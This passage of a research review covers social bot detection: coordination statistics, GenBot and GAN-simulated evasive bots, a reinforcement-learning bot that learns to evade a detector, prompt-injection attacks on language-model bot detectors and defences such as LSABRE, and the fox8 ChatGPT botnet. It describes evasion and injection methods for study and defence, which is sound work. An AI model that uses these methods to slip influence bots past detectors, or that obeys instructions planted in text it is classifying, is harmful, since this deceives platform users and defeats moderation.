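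2 × √[ln(n/k) / (k − 1)]

where n is the number of accounts and k is the size of the group. Among 10,000 accounts, a group of 100 needs an average score of about 0.43, while a group of 10 needs about 1.75. No computer could actually check every group, and faster methods generally need a stronger signal. Combining different kinds of action helps. Four independent kinds with equally strong signals would halve the required score.

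The new scores agreed with the platforms' labels better than earlier published methods had, although the tests were not exactly equivalent. But changing the definition of chance changed how detectable most kinds of action appeared to be. The search programs also found significantly dense groups in nearly every case, including those where they failed to recover the operation, so researchers can't assume that a tight cluster is the campaign.

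Differences in activity can also make similarity scores misleading. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) describes two pairs of accounts from data on a Cuban operation, each with a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. That score was unusually high for the less active pair but below the median expected by chance for the more active pair, because accounts that use many hashtags are bound to share some.

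Allowing for chance can overturn earlier findings. Previous work had suggested that different states coordinated their operations, but a 2025 study by Pantè and others, cited by Iannucci and colleagues, found no statistical evidence of this after adding ordinary accounts for comparison.

The labels in such tests come from the platforms, which sometimes get them wrong. Twitter's October 2018 release attributed 3,841 accounts to the Internet Research Agency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Twitter shares millions of tweets linked to Russia and Iran* (2018). Twitter later gave the number as 3,613 and said it had wrongly tied 228 accounts to Russia. An outside researcher had alerted the company, which now linked those accounts to Venezuela. The tests also cover only operations that platforms caught, so they can't measure how well a method finds the ones that escaped.

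### Fans, protesters and paid campaigns

Even a perfect test for coordination would not show whether anyone was being deceptive. In the example with four accounts, A and B have a similarity of 0.82 whether they are two volunteers in the same campaign or one person running both under fake names. The network records only what they shared, not who they are or why they shared it. A fan club promoting a new single, a protest movement and a paid campaign can all produce the same dense cluster.

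Coordination and deception can also occur separately. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) contrasts activists, who may be coordinated and authentic, with a person who runs a single fake account. It reports that attempts to separate authentic from inauthentic coordination have had only limited success so far. Nizzoli and colleagues cite a 2020 test by Vargas, Emami and Traynor, in which earlier network measures could not distinguish activists and fans from inauthentic groups under realistic conditions.

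Sometimes the trace itself is evidence of deception. In another case study, Pacheco and colleagues found 7,879 Twitter accounts that had shared usernames with other accounts at different times. One group of six accounts passed seven names around, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and seemed to be raising money from both sides. Many honest people share the same link, but it is hard to think of an honest reason to pass usernames around. This trace can only expose operators who swap names, though.

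The content of posts may also help in assessing coordinated groups. Hristakieva, Da San Martino and Conti (2021), in *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media*, measured how much propaganda each coordinated community spread during the 2019 UK election. They argue that coordination and propaganda together give evidence of harm that coordination alone can't. The combination is weaker evidence of inauthenticity, since sincere supporters also spread propaganda.

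The platforms' private data can show that one person controls many accounts, but those data don't settle every case. Pacheco and colleagues mention news reports from 2020 about a coordinated network of teenagers who posted false claims about the US election. If the teenagers used their own names, Sandberg's 2018 description of the ban could have covered them, but Meta's current definition would not.

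## GenBot: simulating future bots to test detectors

Researchers developed classifiers, group detectors and, later, coordination networks by studying campaigns that had already run. For example, the Rome bots probably promoted their candidate in 2013, but the first paper to describe them appeared in 2016. In 2018 the Italian researchers Stefano Cresci, Marinella Petrocchi, Angelo Spognardi and Stefano Tognazzi proposed simulating the next generation of bots to see which ones existing detectors would miss, then repairing the detectors before any operator had built such bots. They published GenBot, their program for the simulation, in 2019.

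### The complaint about reacting

According to *From Reaction to Proaction* (Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues, 2018), bot detection had always followed the same loop. Researchers notice suspicious accounts, study them, design a new technique and start using it. Bot makers then adjust their accounts until the technique stops working, and the researchers have to begin again. Until they have another technique ready, the new bots can operate more or less freely.

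In the 2020 survey, Cresci suggests that this delay may explain why the influence of bots did not seem to fall as the number of detectors rose. This explanation depends on bots having had much influence to begin with, and Cresci notes that studies disagree about whether they did.

The delay matters more because detectors become less accurate once people start using them. Cresci points out that most machine learning assumes that the data are stationary (they don't change over time) and that the environment is neutral (nobody is trying to fool the algorithm). Bot detection violates both assumptions. A spammer who buys followers because a classifier uses follower counts violates both, whereas a news bot that switches to a new posting schedule violates only the first.

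Stationarity has a precise form, which Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, write as two equations:

p_train(Y) = p_use(Y) and p_train(X | Y) = p_use(X | Y)

Y is an account's class (bot or human), and X is its features. The first equation requires bots to be as common when the detector is used as they were in the training data. The second requires bots and humans each to look as they did in the training data. Ordinary cross-validation can't reveal a violation of either requirement.

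### An older idea from computer security

Biggio and colleagues first published their paper in 2014, with spam filters, fingerprint readers and network intrusion in mind. They already contrasted a "reactive" arms race with a "proactive" one, in which designers simulate attacks on a classifier before releasing it. They expected this to slow the race rather than end it, because each new evasion would require more time, skill and money from the attacker.

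They also explained that a useful simulation has to specify the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows about the classifier, and what the attacker can change. There are limits to what an attacker can change. A spammer can misspell words to get past a filter, for example, but the message still has to sell something. They treated finding a classifier's weaknesses and building a classifier without those weaknesses as separate problems, and their method addressed only the first.

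The 2018 proposal draws the same contrast between reaction and "proaction" and presents it as a "revolutionary change" for spambot detection, without citing Biggio and colleagues. It cites Yang and colleagues' work on spammers who evade detection, but describes it as still reactive. That is a little unfair, since Yang's team had tried to predict how spammers would respond, though they didn't build evasive accounts to test their predictions.

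A related line of work in computer vision had made such tests popular. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a trained model fail. In a well-known case, researchers added noise to a picture of a panda, and the model classified it as a gibbon with 99% confidence (cited in Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues, *Adversarial machine learning for protecting against online manipulation*, 2021). Designers can also defend a model by generating many adversarial examples and training it to classify them correctly.

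### From a two-page proposal to GenBot

*From Reaction to Proaction* is two pages long and contains no experiment. It sets out five steps:

1. Represent known bots as digital DNA, the strings of letters that record each account's tweets, replies and retweets.
2. Use a genetic algorithm to produce new generations of these strings.
3. Run current detectors on them.
4. Pick out the simulated bots that escape, since these are the likely threats.
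5. Design new detectors with those threats in mind.

A genetic algorithm needs something it can cut up and recombine, usually a string of symbols. Before digital DNA, researchers had no obvious way to write an account's behaviour as such a string. Cresci and colleagues had also shown in 2017 that they could create artificial strings resembling those of real people. They hoped defenders could now catch many new kinds of bot "from day 0" and would need the old reactive approach only for bots they had not foreseen.

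The first experiment followed in Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues (2019), *On the capability of evolved spambots to evade detection via genetic engineering*. The four researchers tested variants of a genetic algorithm against a detector that compares accounts' behaviour. The paper reports that "a number of" the simulated groups escaped detection, which implies that others did not.

They presented GenBot later that year in *Better Safe Than Sorry*. Like other genetic algorithms, it makes many altered versions of its candidates, scores them, keeps the best and repeats the process. Each candidate is a whole group of strings, because only a group has a common-substring curve, which plots how long a sequence of actions any given number of accounts share. GenBot compares each group's curve with that of 3,474 verified human accounts and keeps the groups whose curves are closest.

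This example of selection uses the area under the curve as a simplified score. Suppose four bots all have the string AACTTCAT, while a group of four people has an area of 6. The bots share all eight letters, so their area is 16. If a random change turns one bot's string into AACTACAT, the other three still share eight letters, but the longest sequence common to all four is now AACT, and the area falls to 14. Changing the last letter of one string instead would have left seven letters in common and an area of 15.5. The first change brings the bots' area closer to the human value, so the program would keep it and build on it.

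The 3,474 people are the same unusual sample used in the 2017 test of detectors, so GenBot's bots may not resemble Twitter users in general.

### How the detectors did

The imitation was close. The area under the simulated group's curve came within 3% of the human one. Cresci and colleagues then compared how well two kinds of detector did on bots before and after the simulated evolution:

| Detector | F1, existing bots | F1, simulated bots |
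|---|---|---|
| Digital DNA | 0.923 | 0.298 |
| Content-based detector | 0.435 | 0.480 |

An F1 of 0.298 is very low. If the test set had equal numbers of bots and people, digital DNA caught between 18% and 35% of the simulated bots, depending on how many people it wrongly flagged.

The content-based detector did slightly better on the simulated bots than on the existing ones, but it was poor at finding either. This result adds little because digital DNA strings record the types of action an account took, not what it wrote, so GenBot could not make the text harder to detect.

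The two scores for existing bots may come from different sets of bots. Both also appear in the 2017 test, where digital DNA had an F1 of 0.923 on the Amazon advertisers and Miller's text-heavy method had an F1 of 0.435 on the Rome retweeters. If Cresci and colleagues reused those figures, the table's rows have different baselines. This would not affect the main finding, since digital DNA had an even higher F1 of 0.977 on the Rome retweeters.

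The method's failure confirmed a weakness that its inventors had already acknowledged in 2017. Shuffling the order of the bots' actions had not been enough to hide them, but GenBot could also change the mix of actions.

### Too varied to be human

Cresci and colleagues also looked for something that would give the simulated bots away, and found that their strings were too random. They measured this with normalised entropy, which for an alphabet of three letters is

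H = −(p_A log₂ p_A + p_C log₂ p_C + p_T log₂ p_T) / log₂ 3

Here p_A, p_C and p_T are the shares of tweets, replies and retweets in an account's string, and a letter that never appears contributes zero. Dividing by log₂ 3, the highest possible value for three letters, scales the result to between 0 and 1.

| Tweets | Replies | Retweets | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
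| 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.36 |
| 67% | 17% | 17% | 0.79 |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 1 |

The simulated bots had values near 1, while people's were around 0.8, meaning that the bots used the three actions almost equally and people favoured one. This is probably because GenBot selected for human-like curves and not for a human-like mix of actions. Bots start out sharing very long sequences, and mixing the actions more evenly is an effective way to break these up.

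The team's papers differ on how evenly people divide their actions. One described the split as almost even, but most individuals can't be dividing theirs that way if the typical human entropy is 0.8. A crowd could still be balanced overall if some people mostly tweet and others mostly retweet.

The simulation revealed this weakness without a real botnet having to exploit it first. A repaired detector could add an entropy check, but Cresci and colleagues completed only the first four of the five steps in their 2018 plan. They did not build or test such a detector, so it is hard to know how well the repair would work. Some real people presumably also have entropy values near 1, and the typical human value doesn't show how many of them a cut-off would wrongly flag.

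An operator could also respond by running the same kind of simulation with human entropy as a second target. Defenders could simulate that response too, and each round would make imitation harder, which is the kind of gain Biggio and colleagues had promised.

GenBot tested a group detector, but the weakness it found in its own bots, their high entropy, can also be measured in single accounts. A single-account detector could in principle look for both this high entropy and the low entropy of existing, monotonous bots.

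### Strings that never ran as accounts

The fall in F1 was close to inevitable. Digital DNA flags groups with unusually long shared sequences, and GenBot kept the groups whose shared sequences were most like those of people. If GenBot succeeds, almost nothing is left for the detector to flag. The result shows that digital DNA is vulnerable to an opponent who optimises against it. It is much weaker evidence that sophisticated bots would escape detectors in general, because GenBot optimised only for human-like shared sequences.

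The assumptions about the attacker's knowledge were realistic, because Cresci and colleagues had published their method in 2016 and anyone could then download the timelines of real people to imitate. The assumptions about what the attacker can change are more doubtful. Cresci and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they optimised the bots' actions so that the bots could achieve their malicious goals while passing as human. But a letter T records only that an account retweeted something, not whether it retweeted the client or something unrelated, so the simulation can't test whether the evolved bots would still be useful to an operator.

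An operator could still use the string as a schedule and put propaganda into whichever slots suited it. About a third of those slots would be replies, though, and believable replies were hard to automate in 2019. The operator would also have to stop the accounts from giving themselves away in other ways. If the Rome bots had varied their actions perfectly but still retweeted the same politician within minutes, a method like SynchroTrap, which compares targets and times, could still have connected them. Digital DNA strings contain neither targets nor times, so GenBot can't be used to test such methods.

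It is also unclear whether real bots would evolve the way GenBot's simulated bots did. The program searches for the closest imitation of people without accounting for its cost. Yang and colleagues had found that spammers used cheap methods, such as buying followers and rewording messages automatically. If operators could evade the detectors of 2019 by changing what their accounts posted, they had little reason to copy the sequence of human actions. Cresci's list of the field's open problems includes how realistic simulated examples are and how well they represent future bots.

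### Bots built for an experiment

The alternative to simulation was to run real accounts on Twitter, as Grimme and colleagues did for their 2017 paper. This was before the experiments with bitcoin retweets and song titles that they reported in 2018. Working with the German television station ProSieben, they set up 30 accounts with invented profiles. Software handled the routine activity, but people wrote the posts because automating good content would have taken far more work than building everything else.

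In eight days the accounts gained about 1,350 followers. They then promoted two harmless, humorous hashtags, which briefly appeared among Germany's top 100 topics but never became a real trend. Afterwards the researchers told the followers that the accounts were bots. Many had mistaken them for people, and their reactions ranged from amusement to anger.

The team ran Botometer on the 27 accounts that had stayed active. The scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.60 and averaged 0.48. Botometer would have caught 11 of the 27 at a threshold of 0.5 and none at 0.7.

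As a group, the bots scored significantly higher than about 1,200 accounts sampled from ordinary Twitter traffic, including when compared only with German accounts. Their timing and connections resembled those of other German users, but their profile data and some features of their language did not. The profile data probably differed because the accounts were so new. Grimme and colleagues note that they could see these differences only because they already knew which accounts belonged together. The comparison accounts were unlabelled and may have included some bots, which would make the difference look smaller than it was.

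This experiment has strengths that GenBot lacks. Its bots were live accounts that won followers and faced a working detector that their designers had not optimised them to evade. Real users could also react to them, which matters because people may notice things that a string of actions doesn't record. In the later song-title experiment, participants noticed that whenever they tweeted on the subject, several bots instantly liked the tweet. Some participants complained, and Twitter suspended all 30 accounts within two days of the campaign's start.

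Live experiments deceive real people, and 27 accounts run by one team for little more than a week can cover only a tiny part of what operators might try. A simulation can generate thousands of variants without deceiving anybody. In the 2021 paper, Cresci and colleagues criticise both kinds of early work, including their own. They write that the genetic simulations were tailored to particular detectors, and that the purpose-built accounts took too much manual labour to repeat on a large scale.

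### Training on the simulated bots

According to the same paper, most adversarial research on bots and fake news had identified attacks but seldom used them to build better detectors. In *The coming age of adversarial social bot detection*, Cresci and Petrocchi (2021) urged other researchers to adopt the approach. By then some teams were using generative networks to produce artificial bots in bulk and training detectors on those bots.

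*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) takes the step that GenBot left out by training detectors on simulated bots, and it also tests them on a real botnet. The study had language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users, then trained detectors to tell the imitations from the originals. The best of these detectors had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.97 on posts from the simulation but only about 0.72 on posts involving the real botnet, where the best existing detector tested reached 0.62. Training on simulated bots therefore helped against real ones, though far less than the scores on simulated data would suggest. Because the botnet's posts were older than the language models in the simulation, the test shows that the training carried over to unfamiliar bots but doesn't show that it would work on future ones.

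## Generated accounts and attacks on learned detectors since 2020

GenBot worked only on sequences of actions. Since then, researchers who simulate bots have mostly used neural networks, which can also learn to produce follower counts, posting habits and text. They describe nearly all of this work as "adversarial", although much of it isn't meant to fool a bot detector.

### How a generative adversarial network works

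A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into artificial examples. The discriminator receives real and artificial examples and estimates the probability that each one is real. Training alternates between the two, adjusting the discriminator so that it makes fewer mistakes and the generator so that the discriminator makes more. The objective is

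min over G, max over D: V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real example, z is a set of random numbers, G(z) is the artificial example made from them, D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an example is real, and E is an average. Suppose D is 0.9 for real examples and 0.2 for artificial ones. Using natural logarithms, V is log 0.9 + log 0.8 = −0.33. If the generator improves until the discriminator can do no better than 0.5 for every example, V falls to −1.39. At that point the artificial examples are, ideally, indistinguishable from the real ones.

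In bot detection, an example is usually a list of one account's features. The discriminator normally learns to distinguish generated bots from real bots, not bots from human accounts. A well-trained generator therefore produces more bots like the ones researchers already have. This helps when they have too few examples, but the training doesn't steer the generator towards bots that a detector would miss.

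### Extra bots for the training set

People outnumber bots in many collections, and a classifier trained on such data can score well while missing many bots. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Malicious Social Robots with Generative Adversarial Networks*, tried to correct this imbalance. Their dataset contained 1,971 people and 462 bots, described by eleven features such as links per tweet and the variation in tweet length. Their GAN learned from the bots in the training data and generated more until the two classes were equal. They then trained a separate neural network to classify accounts.

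For comparison, they tried older ways of adding examples, including several variants of SMOTE. SMOTE places an artificial bot at a random point between two similar real ones. If one bot averages 0.4 links per tweet and the other 0.6, the new one might average 0.47.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original accounts | 0.946 | 0.899 | 0.922 |
| With bots from the best SMOTE variant | 0.966 | 0.950 | 0.958 |
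| With bots from the GAN | 0.977 | 0.956 | 0.966 |

Wu and colleagues report that the GAN raised F1 by 7 percentage points, but the gain is between 4 and 5 by their own figures. They tested on a third of the accounts, which included about 154 bots, so the GAN helped the classifier catch roughly nine more. Its advantage in recall over SMOTE amounts to less than one bot. In another experiment, which varied the number of artificial bots, the GAN raised F1 by between 0.1 and 1.9 points, and an older method did better in two of the five cases.

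All the bots came from the 2017 collection that includes the Rome retweeters. Their number nearly matches that of the Amazon advertisers, so they may nearly all belong to one botnet. If so, the experiment shows that a GAN can help find more bots from a known botnet, which is much easier than finding a new one.

The same group then switched to a conditional GAN in *Using Improved Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks to Detect Social Bots on Twitter* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2020). A conditional GAN gives both networks a label c for each example, so D(x) becomes D(x | c) and G(z) becomes G(z | c). According to *CALEB* (Dialektakis, Dimitriadis and Vakali, 2022), the labels came from a clustering algorithm that grouped the bots by their features, and each cluster counted as a different kind. The researchers could then generate more of the rare kinds instead of mostly copying the common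 ones.

With these extra bots, the classifier had an F1 of 97.56%. That was higher than with SMOTE, random duplication of real bots, or ADASYN, a method similar to SMOTE that adds the most examples where bots are hardest to classify. The score is about one point above the 2019 result, but the two come from separate experiments, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the conditional version.

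Dialektakis and colleagues found almost no benefit from balancing a much larger dataset, which had about 67,000 accounts, 310 features and five kinds of bot. Adding bots generated by a conditional GAN raised F1 from 0.876 to 0.879 and slightly lowered accuracy. Generated bots probably help most when real ones are scarce.

### Three aims that share a name

Researchers use "adversarial" for three aims. Augmentation adds artificial bots to a training set. Robustness testing measures how easily an opponent can fool an existing detector. Hardening trains or redesigns a detector to resist such an opponent.

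A study's title is a poor guide to its aim. The "graph adversarial augmentation" that Hu, Cheng and colleagues propose in *GAA-BD*, for example, is meant to correct the imbalance between people and bots. *Adversarial Botometer* (2024) notes that most earlier studies used GANs for augmentation, but it uses one as the detector's opponent. Its generator trains first on bots and then on people, with the detector's verdicts as feedback, so it learns to imitate people. GenBot, the genetic algorithm of Cresci and colleagues, was also a robustness test.

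*Socialbots on Fire* (Le, Tran-Thanh and Lee, 2021) repeats the complaint behind GenBot that detection always comes too late. Only hardening addresses this complaint directly. Augmentation, as Wu's group used it, makes better use of data about past bots, and robustness testing can reveal a weakness early but does not fix it. However, hardening prepares a detector only for opponents that resemble the simulated ones.

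Dialektakis and colleagues tried to make a detector more robust by adding artificial accounts to its training data. They first trained a random forest on the accounts that Caverlee's group had collected with decoys and published in 2011, and tested it on three newer collections. They then repeated the training and testing with added accounts generated by ADASYN or by a GAN whose discriminator also predicts each account's class.

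| Test collection | Accuracy, 2011 data only | With ADASYN | With the GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilani, 2017 | 59.3% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| Varol, 2017 | 79.2% | 78.5% | 80.7% |
| Accounts tweeting about stocks, 2018 | 57.1% | 59.5% | 62.8% |

The GAN improved the results every time. The largest gain was 5.7 percentage points, which Dialektakis and colleagues call a boost of almost 10%, relative to the original 57.1%. The test is fair in that the GAN had no access to the newer bots.

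It is less clear that the GAN simulated the evolution of bots, as Dialektakis and colleagues argue, because it had learned to imitate accounts from 2011 and had no information about how bots would change. A simpler explanation is that its imperfect copies added variety, which kept the classifier from relying too heavily on quirks of the old collection. An accuracy of 63% is still poor, and the test can't separate new bots from merely unfamiliar ones. The experiments that left out one botnet at a time had shown that classifiers often miss unfamiliar bots of any age.

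A GAN's discriminator can also serve as the detector, which avoids training a separate classifier. *Social Media Bot Detection using Dropout-GAN* (2023) does this with one generator and several discriminators. Using several discriminators is meant to prevent mode collapse, in which a generator keeps producing near-copies of a few examples.

### Bots that learn by trial and error

Le and colleagues simulated bots that act over time. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program gradually learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. One part of the program selected whether to tweet, retweet, reply or mention someone, and another selected whom to approach. The reward depended on how many people the bot could reach through its followers, and a run ended when a detector caught the bot.

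The detector was a random forest that used ten measures of activity, such as replies per tweet. It was trained on nearly 15,000 labelled accounts and had an F1 of about 90% on accounts outside the training set. The simulated bot had no access to the detector's inner workings. Le and colleagues trained the bot on artificial networks and tested it on 90 real ones, which recorded how news articles had spread on Twitter in early 2021. The trained bot usually avoided detection while gaining a large audience.

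This result depends on a generous rule for gaining followers. In the simulation, everyone the bot approaches eventually follows it, after either one interaction or three. The chance of needing three is

1 − (1 + S) / (1 + N)

where S is the number of followers the bot has and N is the number the other user has. If a bot with 49 followers approaches someone with 199, the chance is 1 − 50/200, or 75%. Real people can ignore a bot forever. Le and colleagues say they used this rule because nobody knows the real one.

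Another limitation is that the detector ignored profiles, wording, timing and the network around the account, so the experiment provides little evidence about detectors that use them. Le and colleagues did not test their bots on Botometer, to reduce the risk of misuse. They ran 90 bots together in one larger network but judged each one separately. Bots trained in the same way may well behave similarly, so a group detector might have caught them.

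Le and colleagues released the simulation so that others could develop better detectors with it. They did not build one themselves.

### Detectors that use the network

Many recent detectors are graph neural networks, which start with each account's features and repeatedly mix in the features of linked accounts. After two rounds, the model's description of an account also reflects the account's contacts and their contacts. A bot with a convincing profile may then stand out because its contacts are bots, although links to real people can make it look more human.

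*RoBCtrl* (2025) simulates advanced bots and their evasion strategies, and finds that they make graph-based detectors less accurate on standard datasets. These detectors use network features, and in 2013 Yang's team had rated several such features as especially hard to fake. The paper tests no defences and leaves adversarial training, more robust models and the detection of attack patterns to future work, so it doesn't show how much of this weakness could be fixed.

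The danger from such attacks depends on which links the attacker can change. A researcher can add any link to a stored dataset, but an attacker on a real platform can only make the bots follow one another or follow strangers, and can't make the strangers follow back. A test that lets the attacker add links from real people therefore exaggerates the threat. *RoBCtrl* is more realistic in this respect because it manipulates the bots' own interactions.

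### Detectors built on language models

Some operators now use language models to write their bots' posts, but researchers can also use these models to detect bots. The researcher gives the model an account's profile and tweets and asks whether the account is a bot, and the model answers and explains why. This requires no training on labelled accounts, but it creates a new weakness because the model has to read text that the suspect wrote.

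Orenstein and Birman (2026), in *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, tested this weakness and several defences. They had three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, classify 1,000 bot accounts and 1,000 human accounts from TwiBot-20. Without an attack, Llama classified 90.8% of the accounts correctly and Gemma 89.3%. Mistral labelled almost every account human, so its accuracy was 52%.

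The attacks either rewrote a bot's posts to seem more human or added text that the model might take as an instruction. Both made Llama and Gemma much less accurate, and the added instructions reduced accuracy more.

Most of the defences changed the detector's prompt. One warned the model that someone might have tampered with the account's text. Another added examples of tampering, and a third listed signs to look for, such as repetitive phrasing, an oddly formal tone or a sudden change of topic. For the known-answer check, the prompt asks for a set phrase, and if the phrase is missing from the answer, the account's text may have overridden the instructions. The table shows average accuracy:

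| Defence | Llama, rewritten posts | Gemma, rewritten posts | Llama, added instructions | Gemma, added instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 63.8% | 48.8% | 46.6% |
| Warning only | 79.3% | 63.1% | 38.9% | 24.9% |
| Warning with examples | 84.3% | 58.1% | 25.1% | 23.6% |
| Warning with signs to look for | 85.2% | 56.2% | 80.1% | 54.9% |
| Known-answer check | not applicable | not applicable | 86.3% | 50.3% |

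The list of signs raised Llama's accuracy on rewritten posts by about four points but lowered Gemma's by almost eight. The known-answer check brought Llama most of the way back to its normal accuracy but barely helped Gemma. Some models with a defence did much worse than guessing, perhaps because they often gave no valid answer and the researchers counted that as an error.

### Combining the defences

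Because no single defence worked throughout, Orenstein and Birman combined the best ones in a system called LSABRE. It has three stages:

1. Several models, with different prompts, examine the account and vote on whether someone has tampered with its text.
2. If they suspect tampering, LSABRE adds defensive instructions to the detector's prompt.
3. The detector classifies the account. Accounts that raised no suspicion go straight to this stage.

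| Condition | Accuracy | Bots caught | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.0% | 92.9% | 12.9% |
| Attack, no defence | 72.5% | 56.1% | 11.1% |
| Attack, with LSABRE | 86.2% | 85.5% | 13.0% |

LSABRE recovered almost 14 of the 17.5 points of accuracy lost to the attack. Out of 1,000 bots, the undefended detectors caught 561 and LSABRE caught 855. LSABRE also wrongly flagged slightly more people, about 20 more per 1,000.

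The result is encouraging but probably covers less than it seems to. The 72.5% matches the average for Llama and Gemma under the rewriting attacks alone. With added instructions, their average was about 48%, so the comparison doesn't show how much LSABRE helps against the more damaging attacks. Orenstein and Birman also chose LSABRE's components based on how well each had done in the earlier experiments. If they scored the finished system on the same 2,000 accounts, as seems likely, 86.2% is somewhat too high.

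TwiBot-20 is also easy to classify without reading any posts. Hays and colleagues had reached 82% accuracy on it just by checking whether Twitter had verified each account. Rewriting posts can't change an account's verification status, so this check would have done nearly as well under attack as LSABRE.

Accuracy also fell without any attack. When Orenstein and Birman repeated the basic test about six months later, Llama's accuracy had fallen by 6 points and Gemma's by 10. They suggest that updates to the models may be responsible. But a fixed copy of an open model, run without randomness, should give the same answers, so something in the software or set-up had probably changed. The drops are as large as several of the effects the study measures.

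LSABRE's false positive rate of about 13% is probably too high for industrial use, although Orenstein and Birman call it low enough. If 15% of accounts are bots, LSABRE would flag about 128 bots and 111 people in every 1,000 accounts, so nearly half of the flagged accounts would belong to people. The undefended detector has almost the same problem, so the defence did not cause it.

### How realistic are the simulated opponents?

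The studies make very different assumptions about what the opponent knows. In ordinary augmentation, the generator never receives a bot detector's classifications. The bots in *Adversarial Botometer* and *Socialbots on Fire* do, and can use them to learn to evade the detector. Such access would have been realistic for Botometer before 2023, when anyone could score thousands of accounts a day for free. It is less realistic for a platform's private detector, because the operator may lose an account with each failure and can't tell from a suspension which behaviour caused it.

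Orenstein and Birman's attackers also have no access to the detector's internals. The study describes its attacks as adaptive, but none of the methods it explains uses knowledge of LSABRE. An operator who knew about the voting stage could try to evade it too, but the experiments don't measure how often this would work.

The features an attacker can change matter just as much. The GANs of Wu's group and of Dialektakis and colleagues produce lists of numbers that may not be possible for a real account. A generator can simply raise a follower count, while an operator has to buy or attract the followers. Orenstein and Birman avoid this problem by changing only text, arguing that profile data are hard to fake and connections are expensive. Text is certainly easier to change, but followers are cheap to buy.

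Dialektakis and colleagues, like Orenstein and Birman, tested their detectors on stored accounts rather than on a live platform. LSABRE's models were also small ones from 2023 and 2024, far weaker than the best available when the study appeared. In 2010, Stringhini's team ran a classifier on live Twitter accounts and had the company check the results. A similar trial of a hardened detector could also show how operators respond once it starts removing their bots, which researchers can't learn from stored accounts.

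## The fox8 botnet and accounts written by language models

The attacks LSABRE faced came from researchers testing their own detector, but by early 2023 a real operator was using ChatGPT to write posts for more than a thousand Twitter accounts. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) describe how they found these accounts and why existing detectors missed them. They named the botnet fox8, after a fake news site it promoted.

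### A botnet that gave itself away

In 2023, ChatGPT's refusals typically included the phrase "as an AI language model". A program that posted whatever ChatGPT returned would sometimes post one of these refusals. Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for the phrase and found it in 12,226 tweets that 9,112 accounts posted between October 2022 and April 2023.

Most of the 9,112 accounts probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers, including 76 of the 100 that the researchers checked by hand. But some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, which posed as news outlets, copied articles from publications such as Forbes and urged visitors to install suspicious software. All three sites shared an IP address and were registered within two days in February 2023. The researchers found 1,140 accounts that linked to at least one of the sites and called them the fox8 botnet.

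The average fox8 account had 74 followers, followed 140 accounts and had tweeted about 150 times. Most of the accounts were more than seven years old. Many posted selfies stolen from other sites, and their profiles often mentioned cryptocurrency, the botnet's main subject. Each account followed about 13 others in the botnet, with little variation. Two fox8 accounts were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two of the other accounts that had posted the phrase.

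On average, a fox8 bot's posts were 26% original tweets, 36% replies and 38% retweets or quotes. That mix has a normalised entropy of 0.99, close to that of GenBot's simulated bots and above the typical human value of about 0.8. Individual accounts differed from the average, so many of them must have had lower entropy. Yang and Menczer suspect that a single program chose every account's actions at random, using the same probabilities.

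The refusals also give some idea of what the operator asked for. Of 1,205 self-revealing tweets, 81% were refusals to write something harmful or hateful. Another 12% came from requests that ChatGPT could not carry out, such as browsing Twitter to reply to a particular tweet. Harmless requests seldom lead to refusals, so they rarely appear among these tweets, and the 81% figure doesn't mean that most of the botnet's posts were hateful.

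### How the detectors scored fox8

Botometer, which was trained before ChatGPT existed, caught almost none of the fox8 accounts at a threshold of 2.5 out of 5. Yang and Menczer, who both worked on Botometer, add that even experts can't easily recognise a fox8 account from that account alone.

"Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet" also tests two detectors of machine-written text. GPTZero gave scores near zero even to tweets whose text identified them as ChatGPT output. OpenAI's own detector gave those tweets high scores, but its scores for the bots' other tweets ranged from 0 to 100. Both tools work poorly on short texts, and joining an account's tweets into one long text didn't help.

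Averaging the OpenAI scores for each account's tweets worked better. The bots averaged 57.7, with a standard deviation of 2.6, and the human accounts averaged 48.6, with a standard deviation of 9.7. The best threshold, 52.7, gave an F1 of 0.84. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, that threshold catches about 97% of the bots but also flags about a third of the human accounts.

Yang and Menczer confirmed the problem by applying the threshold to 1,986 accounts from a random sample of Twitter activity in May 2023. It flagged 815 of them, or 41%. When they read the 250 accounts with the highest scores, only a few looked suspicious. Some of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets, and even "thank you" and "amen" scored above 60.

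Yang and Menczer concluded that methods for finding coordinated accounts could detect fox8, since its bots shared links and hashtags and interacted with one another. But they didn't run such a method, and the shared links are weak evidence because they had used those links to select the accounts. The dense network of mutual following is better evidence because they didn't use it in the selection.

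### What a more careful operator would do

Yang and Menczer's search could find only accounts that had posted a self-revealing tweet. Such tweets were rare, about one for each of the 1,140 accounts, so other accounts under the same control probably never posted one. The botnet may therefore have been considerably larger than the part they found.

An operator could have prevented the slips with a few lines of code that discard any post containing the telltale phrase. Using a model without safeguards would also result in far fewer refusals. Yang and Menczer expected operators to take both precautions and called fox8 "likely the tip of the iceberg". That is plausible, but we can't estimate the number of careful operators from a search that finds only careless ones.

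Some operators kept making such mistakes. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examines an AI-driven influence campaign that leaked some of the instructions given to its language model. Such mistakes can provide strong evidence about a particular campaign, but we can't use them to estimate how common these campaigns are.

### Which signals language models weaken

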